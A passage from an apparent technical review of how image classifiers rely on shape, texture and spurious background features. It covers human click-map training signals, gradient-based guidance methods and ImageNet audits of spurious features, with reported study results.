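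The calibration may not explain the reversal. In a preliminary test by Jiang and colleagues, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion. Gaussian blur also removes some contour structure along with texture. Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved 58% of a score for contour structure, compared with 86% for their edge-keeping filter. Some of the loss that the newer study attributes to texture could therefore come from weakened outlines. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the operations, the models and the measurements behind the index.

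So whether a ResNet-50 is found to rely more on shape or on texture currently depends on how researchers remove each one. A developer could use any of these tests as a requirement, but a model that passes one may fail another.

### Shape as the arrangement of parts

People kept 97% of their accuracy when the photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so a single part is often enough to identify an object. To test whether a model can use the whole object, an experimenter needs images that can't be identified from individual parts.

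*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a second. A model scores a point only if it recognises both objects. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts. Unlike the shape-bias ratio, this score cannot rise because a model recognises texture less well.

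Among 86 trained models, the best approached human performance and the worst were near chance. ResNet-50 recognised both objects in 16.7% of pairs. Two vision transformers of the same size both had about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, but on the pairs the one trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6% and the one trained on captioned pictures scored 77.8%. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that models cannot work out the answer from the joins between pieces.

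Training on stylised images and adversarial training each raised shape bias a great deal but barely raised this score. A network can evidently stop relying on texture without learning to recognise whole objects, perhaps by using local edges instead.

The researchers also studied how one high-scoring model, DINOv2, achieves its score. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels. It divides an image into small patches and passes information between them. When the researchers restricted this exchange in the middle layers to patches one or two steps apart, the score fell sharply. Restricting it to more distant patches made little difference.

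Vision scientists have studied the arrangement of parts for decades, mostly in people. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, observe that theories of object recognition agree that shape is important but not on how the brain represents it. They found that networks trained on photographs predicted human judgements on several standard sets of shapes. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describe their earlier experiments, which found that networks had no sensitivity to global shape. These findings are compatible if human judgements on the standard sets depend largely on local contours.

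The task a network is trained on also affects which features it uses. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024), Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole altered photographs of faces and measured how much the internal activations of face-recognition networks changed. Moving the eyes further apart or changing the distance from nose to mouth had a larger effect than substituting another person's eyes or mouth. All faces have the same parts in roughly the same order, so learning the spacing between them can help a network tell people apart, though it may not help a network separate cats from trucks.

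### Can anyone write down what a shape is?

Morgenstern, Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity*, come closest to a definition of shape that a computer can apply. They calculated 109 existing measures of an outline for 25,712 animal silhouettes. One measure, solidity, is the share of an outline's convex hull (the area inside a rubber band stretched around it) that the shape fills. It stays the same when the shape rotates but changes when the shape swells. The direction of the longest axis changes when the shape rotates but stays the same when it swells. No single measure stays the same under every change that people ignore and also responds to every change that they notice.

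The researchers reduced the 109 descriptions to 22 dimensions, which capture over 95% of the variation among the silhouettes. The first dimension captures less than 19%. Distances in this space predicted how similar people found unfamiliar shapes better than CNNs did, although the researchers had not fitted the model to any human judgements. For familiar animals, the full set of 109 descriptions gave a correlation of 0.63 with people's judgements. People's knowledge of what the animals were probably influenced the remaining variation in their judgements.

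This is much more explicit than "use shape", but it still wouldn't work as a specification for a classifier. It describes only the outer contour and omits the inner contours that Geirhos and colleagues count as part of shape. It also runs into the grounding problem, since a program has to find the silhouette before it can measure it. Finally, measuring how similar two outlines are doesn't determine whether the objects belong to the same category. A sleeping cat and a leaping cat have very different outlines, and the 22 dimensions don't specify that both are cats.

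### Does using shape make a model more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape makes a network more robust to image corruption, because rain or noise disturbs a surface more than an outline. Training on stylised and ordinary images together reduced a ResNet-50's error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network trained only on stylised images, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the network trained only on ordinary images. It handled noise better than that network but most kinds of blur worse.

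Stylised training both makes texture useless and exposes the network to a wide variety of surfaces. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training on edge maps, line drawings extracted from photographs by a program, which keep the contours and add no new styles. On 400 cue-conflict images, an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the shape answer 63 times, one trained with stylised images 144 times, and one trained with edge maps 155 times. Yet only the stylised images consistently improved performance on corrupted photographs.

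Mummadi and colleagues then applied painting styles to edge maps, which produced the strongest shape bias. Blending these painted edge maps with the original photographs restored the natural textures and lowered shape bias considerably, yet it gave the greatest robustness. They conclude that variety of style produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

They also found that adjusting only the parameters that rescale an ordinary network's activations raised its shape bias considerably. The network must already have represented shape without relying on it much.

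Another source of contours is the event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, so edges stand out in its data. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), Kihara, Yasuki and Taki trained a ResNet-34 on photographs while also pushing its answers towards those of a network trained on event data. The ResNet's shape bias rose substantially, and it coped better with fine-grained noise and heavy JPEG compression. It coped worse with heavy pixelation, which breaks up contours, and its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

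The anagram score correlates more strongly with robustness than shape bias does. Across the models that Doshi and colleagues tested, its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For reliance on the object rather than the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. These results are encouraging, but they only compare existing models, and the high scorers also tend to have been trained on larger and more varied image collections. Nobody has yet shown that raising a given model's score would make it rely less on backgrounds.

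### When texture is the evidence

For many ImageNet classes, texture is the intended feature. People recognise a honeycomb, for example, by its repeating cells, whatever its outline. When Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. A rule against using texture would remove legitimate evidence along with the shortcut.

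The rule fits even less well outside everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of everyday images, five of medical images and five of satellite images, and repeated their suppression tests. Networks for everyday images lost the most accuracy when shape was disrupted. Networks for satellite images relied more on texture than the others, and they also relied on colour. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so the reliance on texture is roughly what a person would expect. Most of the medical networks lost much of their accuracy without colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Texture mattered moderately for images of tissue and blood cells and little for images of skin and the retina.

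Burgert and colleagues attribute the medical result to the diagnostic value of colour. Their test cannot establish that, because it measures only which features the networks use. In a stained tissue sample, colour may distinguish one kind of cell from another. It may also vary with the dye a laboratory uses, and if that laboratory receives the most serious cases, colour becomes a proxy for the diagnosis. Removing colour would reduce accuracy in either case. Geirhos and colleagues recommended shape-based training only where knowledge of the field suggests that shape is the better guide, so someone who knows what the images show must still choose the feature.

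## Human click maps: marking the parts of an image that matter

People who can't say whether they recognise a cat by its shape or its fur can still point to the parts of a photograph that help them. A map of those parts can serve as a specification, so nobody has to describe a cat. It can also exclude shortcuts that nobody has noticed, as long as they lie outside the marked parts.

### Two games for collecting maps

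In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) collected click maps with Clicktionary, a two-player online game. The teacher sees a photograph 300 pixels wide, and the student sees a blank canvas. As the teacher moves the mouse over the photograph, squares of it 18 pixels wide appear on the student's canvas until the student types the right name, such as "dog". Pairs who need fewer squares score better, so the teacher has a reason to start with the most informative part. Once the squares start appearing, the teacher can't pause or jump to another part of the picture, which makes it hard to give hints by drawing.

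Sixty people played, covering 200 ImageNet photographs. The map for a photograph shows the average number of squares that landed on each pixel. To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the players into two random groups and compared the groups' maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.88 for one set of 100 photographs and 0.79 for the other.

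Matching pairs of players online was too slow for a larger collection. *Learning what and where to attend* by Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describes ClickMe, a game that replaced the student with a neural network. The player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints over the most informative parts. The network receives only those parts, slightly enlarged. The round ends when the right category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds, and the player earns points for the time left. Over eight months in 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs, or about 2.4 per photograph.

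Players usually painted the faces of animals, even of snakes, and the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles. Maps that two different players made of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different photographs.

The researchers also tested whether the painted parts are enough for recognition. They showed 120 people pictures with only some of the pixels visible and gave them 0.55 seconds to decide whether each showed an animal. When the visible pixels were those that ClickMe players rated most important, people reached their best performance with 6% of the image showing. A second group saw the pixels that attract attention when people look at a picture without any task, and needed the whole image to reach their best performance.

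### Turning a map into a training rule

To train a network on these maps, engineers need to compare them with an attribution map, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to the network's decision. The simplest kind is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In the earlier two-number bird example, where the score is w_s × s + w_b × b, the gradient is just the two weights. After ordinary training they are 0.2 for the bird and 0.4 for the background, so the map marks the background as twice as important.

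Engineers then add a term to the quantity that training reduces:

loss = error on the labels + λ × mismatch between the network's map and the human map,

where λ sets how much the mismatch counts. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a version in which people mark the pixels to ignore. With A = 1 for those pixels and 0 for the rest, the loss for one image is

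error on the labels + λ₁ × Σ (A_d × g_d)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²,

where g_d is the gradient at pixel d, taken from the logarithms of the class probabilities, and θ stands for the network's weights. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. It can properly be near zero when the network is already sure of its answer.

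In the bird example, marking the background as irrelevant adds a penalty proportional to w_b². Every pair of weights with w_s + 2w_b = 1 fits the labels, but only w_s = 1, w_b = 0 also avoids the penalty. The map therefore determines the weights even under perfect confounding, when the labels alone are not enough. If people mark the bird and the engineers penalise everything else, the penalty also covers an unnoticed watermark in the corner, but not a camera tint, which affects the bird as well.

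Ross and colleagues tested this on Decoy MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square corresponds to the digit, but in the test images it is random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% on the test when there were no squares. Penalising the gradient at the squares corrected the problem.

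### The neural harmonizer

The penalty used by Ross and colleagues needs a yes-or-no mark for each pixel, while click maps are graded. The neural harmonizer, from *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* by Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), trains a network to match a graded map φ:

loss = λ₁ × Σ_i ‖ z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺ ‖ + error on the labels + λ₂ × Σ θ².

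- g is the network's gradient map for the image.
- P_i makes the i-th of several versions of a map, each more blurred and smaller than the last. Comparing all of them rewards the network for attending to roughly the right area even if the fine detail differs.
- z subtracts a map's average and divides by its standard deviation. Gradients can be of any size, and this step leaves only their pattern.
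- The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so that only areas of above-average importance count.

For photographs without a click map, training uses only the label error and the penalty on large weights.

The z step makes training easier but weakens the specification. Suppose a bird fills 1,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel photograph. The human map is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and the network's gradient is 2 at every bird pixel and 1 at every background pixel. Standardising makes both maps 3 on the bird and −0.33 elsewhere, so the mismatch is zero. But brightening every background pixel by a small amount moves the score 4.5 times as far as brightening every bird pixel by the same amount, because there are nine times as many background pixels, each with half the gradient. The penalty used by Ross and colleagues would count all 9,000 background gradients, whereas the harmonizer counts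 none, so a network can match the human map perfectly while its score still depends mostly on the background.

### How closely 84 networks agree with people

Fel and colleagues used the click maps to compare 84 existing networks with people. For each photograph, they calculated the rank correlation between the network's gradient map and the average ClickMe map. They divided this by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means that a network agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

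DenseNet121 had the highest agreement with the human maps, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22% agreement, about the same as a BagNet that was 63% accurate. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than a single fixed map, the average of all the ClickMe maps, which favours the centre of the image whatever the photograph shows. A score of 20% or 30% is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the same parts as people.

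The researchers then trained four networks with the harmonizer. Agreement rose for all of them, and most also became more accurate. A vision transformer changed the most. Its agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about four points. Agreement with the Clicktionary maps, which the researchers hadn't used in training, also improved.

The harmonizer trains the same gradient maps that the comparison measures, so better agreement was to be expected. A second experiment tested behaviour instead. The researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in the 200 Clicktionary photographs and asked 199 people whether each picture showed an animal. They gave the same pictures to the networks. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels in much the same way as people's did, although nobody had trained it to do this. An ordinary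 transformer needed more of the pixels. This is good evidence that harmonizing changes how a network uses the marked parts. But the researchers had replaced the rest of each picture with scrambled noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would still follow a misleading background.

The detail in the maps seems to matter. In the ClickMe study, Linsley and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with an added attention module, a component that strengthens or weakens the signal from each part of the image. On test photographs from the ClickMe collection, the model's error rate was 53.9% without human maps and 49.3% when the module had learned to match them. Replacing each map with a plain rectangle around the painted area gave an error rate of 58.1%, worse than with no human guidance.

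### Larger models and captioning models

By 2025, many networks matched people's accuracy on ImageNet. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared models from a large public library with the ClickMe maps and again found that agreement increased with accuracy up to a point, then dropped steeply. The network closest to people was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 38% from 2022, because they used smoothed gradients and a different set of models.

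They conclude that the most accurate networks use strategies unlike people's, including relying on background textures and even written labels in the picture. The 2022 comparison left open whether the newer networks have learned better ways to recognise objects or are exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, since a falling correlation with click maps fits both explanations.

The result for the adversarially trained network complicates the case for the method, because Moayeri and colleagues found that such networks depended less on the object, relative to the background, than any other group they tested. Adversarial training may increase agreement with people by removing much of the speckle from a gradient map, which brings it closer to a smooth human map whatever the network relies on. The two findings are compatible because, as in the 10,000-pixel example, a map can rank the bird's pixels above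 the lake's while the lake has more influence in total. A developer who chose a network by its agreement with people could therefore end up with one that relies more on backgrounds.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* compares people with captioning models. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded where 49 people looked in 200 photographs, so their human maps show eye movements rather than deliberate choices. Some participants described the scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers trained four models on the same captions, pairing each of two image-reading components with each of two writing components. They made the models' maps from attention weights, internal numbers that set how much a model draws on each patch of the image as it writes.

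The writing component made the most difference. Models with an older design, which carries a running memory from word to word, reached 81% to 89% of the agreement between people. Those with a transformer, which draws on all the words so far, reached 47% to 74%. But the models that agreed best with people had diffuse maps that changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did, while the transformers' maps were more sharply focused and changed more. The average correlation between two viewers' gaze patterns was only about 0.25 to 0.27, so a diffuse map that covers the likely places can come close to the level of agreement between people.

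### Whether the network's map shows what it uses

How closely a network's attribution map matches human maps can depend on the method used to make it. In the Clicktionary study, Linsley and colleagues used three methods to make maps for the network VGG16. Maps made by tracing the output back through the layers had a correlation of 0.33 with the human maps. Maps based on the network's sensitivity to each pixel had a correlation of 0.03, and maps from a method designed to locate objects had correlations of 0.10 and 0.06 on the two sets of photographs.

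*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes another weakness of gradients as a training target. The gradient at a training image measures only how the network's output responds to very small changes to that image. In the bird example, the background signal is always +2 or −2. A network's response to it could be flat near both values but climb steeply between them. The gradient for the background would then be almost zero at every training image, and so would the penalty, even though switching the background from water to land would reverse the answer. Similarly, when Heo and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional data, its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant input near each training point but curved elsewhere. Strongly penalizing large weights straightened the boundary, but this also makes it harder for a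 network to learn from the relevant features.

Their alternative changes the marked pixels and requires the answer to stay right:

loss = error on x + α × the largest error on x + ε × m, for any change ε of up to κ per pixel,

where m marks the irrelevant pixels. This is adversarial training restricted to the part of the image that people have ruled out. It works less well when that part is large, because the worst change becomes hard to find. To show this, the researchers analysed a linear model with one relevant but slightly noisy input and D irrelevant inputs that always equal the label. If the noise in the relevant input has a variance of 1/K, training with random changes to the irrelevant inputs gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10 and D = 90, that is 0.1, and the irrelevant inputs share the other 0.9. In most photographs the background has far more than 90 pixels.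 Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining this method with the gradient penalty.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, extended the gradient penalty beyond the training images. They penalise the largest gradient the marked pixels can have when those pixels are changed by up to a set amount. In the example, this would detect the steep part of the curve if the allowed change were large enough to reach it. The exact maximum is too hard to compute, so they estimate it by random sampling, by an adversarial search, or by calculating an upper bound. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the upper-bound version.

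| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty at the training images | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Gradient penalty plus changed pixels (Heo and colleagues) | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Limit on the gradient after any allowed change (Ghitu and colleagues) | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

On skin lesions, the new method's gain over the previous one is well within the variation between runs, though the random-sampling version reached 78.2%. On Decoy MNIST, the new method worked almost as well when only a fifth of the training images had masks. In the skin-lesion photographs, the masks covered coloured patches that researchers already knew were a shortcut. So the results show that a network can learn to ignore a region specified in advance, which is an easier problem than the one click maps are meant to solve.

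Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested directly whether a model with a better map also behaves differently. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that depended on the type of garment, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared several ways of using the garment's outline during training.

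Training the network to keep its attribution map inside the outline raised the share of attribution there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with a random shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the images showing only what was inside the outline raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues explain this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Networks can learn to produce the map people want while changing little else.

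The test was limited to artificial pictures and to simple gradients as the training signal, without the improvements by Ghitu and colleagues. The researchers also set the strength of each method by its accuracy on images with a random shortcut, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have. Even so, the comparison suggests that the marked region is more useful for editing the training images than as a target for the network's explanations.

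### What the clicks leave out

Like the heat map over a pedestrian's legs, a click map marks a place but not the property to use there. Shape and texture occupy the same pixels, so no map can specify which one a network should prefer. This limit mattered in the experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues. The tint remained on the garment after they had removed everything else, and training on the cut-out garments helped less with this shortcut than with the square or the background.

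Players may also not know which parts of an image they use to recognise it. They knew the category and chose parts that would help a partner, which is a different task from recognising an unfamiliar picture. Clicktionary pairs who needed few squares produced more concentrated maps than pairs who needed more, so even successful players used different strategies. In the test with 6% of the pixels, the chosen parts were enough to tell animals from other things, but people who see a whole photograph may also rely on other parts, including the background. If they do, penalising the network for using anything that players left unpainted holds it to a stricter standard than people meet.

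The partner in ClickMe was a network trained on ImageNet, which raises another doubt. If players had learned which features it responded to, their maps would reflect those features, and a model trained on the maps would learn them too. Linsley and colleagues argue that this didn't happen. Players averaged 380 rounds across 1,000 categories and couldn't see what the network was shown. The 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.6% of rounds in both halves of their play, which suggests they didn't learn what the network responded to. On ten photographs used in both games, the correlation between the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps was 0.59.

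This is stronger evidence against learning by the players than against any influence of the network. The network still ended about half of the rounds, so its recognition affected how much of each object people painted. The best reassurance is the later comparison by Fel and colleagues, who found that the most accurate networks showed the same decline in agreement with the Clicktionary maps, which pairs of people had made together.

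## ImageNet audits: sorting learned features into essential and incidental

People make click maps before anyone knows which features a network uses. In an audit, researchers first train a network on the labels, then list features it has learned and ask people to judge each one. People only have to recognise a bad feature when they see it, so nobody has to define an otter or guess in advance that a network might rely on water.

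### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) audited an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 units, each of which produces a number, called its activation, for every image. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these activations. Singla and Feizi chose an adversarially trained network because its units tend to respond to patterns people can recognise. They later used their findings to test ordinary networks.

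For each class i, they ranked the units by

importance of unit j = (average activation of j on images the network assigns to i) × (weight from j to i)

and kept the top five. For example, a unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the class score on average, so it ranks above a unit with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.1, which adds only 0.4.

Five crowd workers then judged each unit. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of those images that a program had altered to activate the unit more strongly. The altered copies helped when a heatmap covered two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

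The workers decided whether the highlighted pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose the main object, Singla and Feizi labelled the unit "core", meaning the pattern is always part of the object. Otherwise they labelled it "spurious", meaning the pattern tends to accompany the object but isn't part of it.

The audit covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mostly ones on which classifiers did especially well or badly. Workers judged 1,000 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs to be core and 160 to be spurious. In 93 classes at least one unit was spurious, and in "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt" all five were.

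To extend these labels to more images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images in each class that most activated a unit and kept the heatmaps as masks. This produced 52,521 images with marked regions, although workers had looked at only five images per unit. To check the masks, other workers compared the top five of the 65 images with the bottom five for every spurious unit. In 152 of the 160 cases (95%), most workers agreed that both sets of heatmaps highlighted the same thing.

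### Testing networks with the masks

The masks let researchers disturb one feature at a time. Singla and Feizi added random noise z to an image x in proportion to the mask m:

altered image = x + σ × z × m.

People can still easily recognise the picture with noise at σ = 0.25. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified about 95% of the training images labelled "drake", a male duck. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on a spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on a core feature did.

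Some of that difference arose because the spurious masks often let more noise through. For 15 example classes, Singla and Feizi also reported results with the amounts of noise roughly matched. The spurious region still mattered more in 11 of them, including "drake". In the other four, all birds, noise on the core region did more damage. For "house finch", the drops were 60 points for the core region and 25 for the spurious one. The count of 34 classes is therefore probably too high.

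### Ranking otters by how much water they come with

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious units in 357 of them. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), they use these units to sort ordinary photographs, so they don't need to add noise. For each class they calculate

spuriosity of an image = average, over the class's spurious units, of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation.

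For otters, the spurious feature is water. Suppose a single unit detects it, with a mean activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over all otter photographs. A photograph of an otter in a lake with an activation of 3 gets a score of +2, and one of an otter on a rock with an activation of 1 gets −2. Ranking the photographs by score puts otters in rippling water first and otters on land last, so the counterexamples already in the collection are easy to find.

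Wang and colleagues then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class. All 89 models they tested did better on the high-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points on average. The models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.69. The researchers conclude that training data matter more than network design, which supports using one network's units to audit others.

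A gap doesn't prove that a model relies on water, since otters on land may also be harder to recognise because of their pose or because grass hides them. But the gaps can guide a repair. The researchers retrained only the final layer of five networks, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each class. This reduced the average gap to less than 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Part of the gap closed because the networks got worse on the high-ranked images.

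In about 16% of the classes, the gap was reversed. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54 points lower on the high-ranked images, which prominently show the rest of the car. These images often contain objects from several ImageNet classes, so a network that answers with a type of car may correctly name an object in the picture but not match its label. In the five classes with the largest reversed gaps, 80% of the high-ranked images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked images.

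### Features that are enough on their own

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful if it can cause a network to predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a hummingbird feeder is harmful if a network predicts "hummingbird" for an image with a feeder but no bird.

They examined combinations of units rather than single units. For each class, they found the directions in which the training images' weighted activations vary most. Different directions tend to pick out different groups of photographs, such as hummingbirds at feeders. The contributions of all the directions, plus a constant, add up to the class score. To see what a direction represents, they used a program to change a plain grey image so that the direction's contribution increased. For one hummingbird direction, the resulting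 image showed a feeder but no bird.

A researcher reviewed ten directions per class, at about 45 seconds a class, and finished all of ImageNet in roughly 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained.

The team then searched another photo collection for images that showed a feature without its object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Some show bees on a hummingbird feeder, and four networks classify them as "hummingbird" although "bee" is an available class. The photographs are unaltered, so these errors are more direct evidence that the networks rely on the feature than a drop in accuracy under noise is. But Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks got wrong, so the dataset shows that these errors happen but doesn't measure how often.

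They scored each network by how often it gave a real photograph of the object a higher probability for the object's class than a photograph of the feature alone, so a perfect score is 1. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.75 and 0.88, and the best of those first trained on larger collections reached about 0.92. A network with a good score can still make many errors. One scored 0.93 on "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". Photographs of ice hockey with no puck were all labelled "puck". The researchers think the network never learned what a puck looks like, because pucks are often tiny or out of view in the training photographs.

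The list of harmful features can also serve directly as a specification. A method called SpuFix removes their support for the class:

new score = old score − sum of max(contribution, 0) over the harmful directions.

This requires no retraining. On the audited network, it raised the average score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The improvement was smaller when the researchers transferred the directions to other networks. For a large ConvNeXt, for example, the score rose from 0.803 to 0.819.

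### Hard cases for the definition

Singla and Feizi first told their workers that a feature was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because people can still recognise a dog when its limbs are missing from the picture. Under the final wording, workers judge whether the feature is part of the object, so limbs count as core.

This wording gives a clear answer for fingers and sticking plasters, since a finger isn't part of a plaster and most fingers don't have one. Yet noise on the fingers lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on "Band Aid" by 43 points, while a similar amount of noise on a core region lowered it by 6. The answer is also clear for a cage around a shark. Divers may photograph sharks from inside cages, but a network shouldn't classify an empty cage as a shark.

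The division is less clear for shops. A shopfront is part of a bookshop, so it should be core, but it doesn't distinguish bookshops from other shops. Neuhaus and colleagues list it as a harmful feature because networks predict "bookshop" from the fronts of other shops. Books are separate objects from a bookcase, so Wang and colleagues count them as spurious, but holding books is what makes a set of shelves a bookcase. When the researchers cut the book area of one photograph into squares and rotated them, a network classified the altered photograph as a tobacco shop.

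The right label also depends on the class. Flowers are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly", so a developer can't simply make a network ignore flowers everywhere. Nearly two-thirds of the spurious features Wang and colleagues found were core for some other class.

Habitat is the hardest case to classify, because it can be real evidence of a species. Workers who follow the instructions must label a lake as background, and therefore as spurious. Singla and Feizi also give a more formal definition, in which they assume that spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known. This assumption is reasonable when a photograph shows the whole bird clearly, but it can fail when the bird is blurred. Suppose a blurred outline fits two equally common species, and water appears in 90% of photographs of the first and 10% of photographs of the second.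 Seeing water then raises the probability of the first species from 50% to 90%. A birdwatcher would also use the water as evidence, though the inference would fail in a zoo that keeps both species beside ponds.

Neuhaus and colleagues' standard handles this better because it lets a network use water as evidence for "duck", as long as water doesn't lead it to answer "duck" when no duck is present. They point out that people use context too. But their test detects only false positives, so it would not reveal that a network fails to recognize ducks on land. The spuriosity ranking could.

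### Finding a proxy that nobody suspects

Audits have found proxies that people weren't looking for. Wang and colleagues kept the units of their ImageNet network and trained a new final layer to distinguish blond from brown hair in the celebrity photographs, where the known proxy was sex. Some important units responded to faces instead of hair, and the images that activated them most differed in skin colour from those that activated them least. The researchers concluded that a network may associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on brown-skinned people with blond hair.

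Audits also miss proxies. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird" and "koala", reviewers using Singla and Feizi's method had reported no spurious feature. One reason is that a class's five most important units may all respond to nearly the same thing. For "groom", four units had nearly identical top images, and workers called three of them spurious and one core. The method also works only when the proxy has a visible location. The camera tint in the earlier example with three signals affects every pixel, so a heatmap couldn't single it out.

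Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether common explanation methods can reveal an unknown proxy. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They classed a network as flawed if adding the planted signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

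They compared attribution maps with two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a property the user chose beforehand. Training-example rankings list the training images that most affected a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag or stripes and used images that contained them, the attribution maps and concept scores could reveal the network's reliance on them. The blurred background was much harder to detect. On images without the planted signal, the concept scores of flawed and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. The attribution maps differed somewhat, but a user with only one network has no normal network's maps for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The maps also highlighted the tag even for networks that didn't rely on it.

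The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew about the possible proxies. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
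|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, maps and concept scores made people slightly more doubtful about the flawed model, but their rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting it. Only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for comparing explanation methods when the proxy is unknown. According to its subtitle, some of these methods may work.

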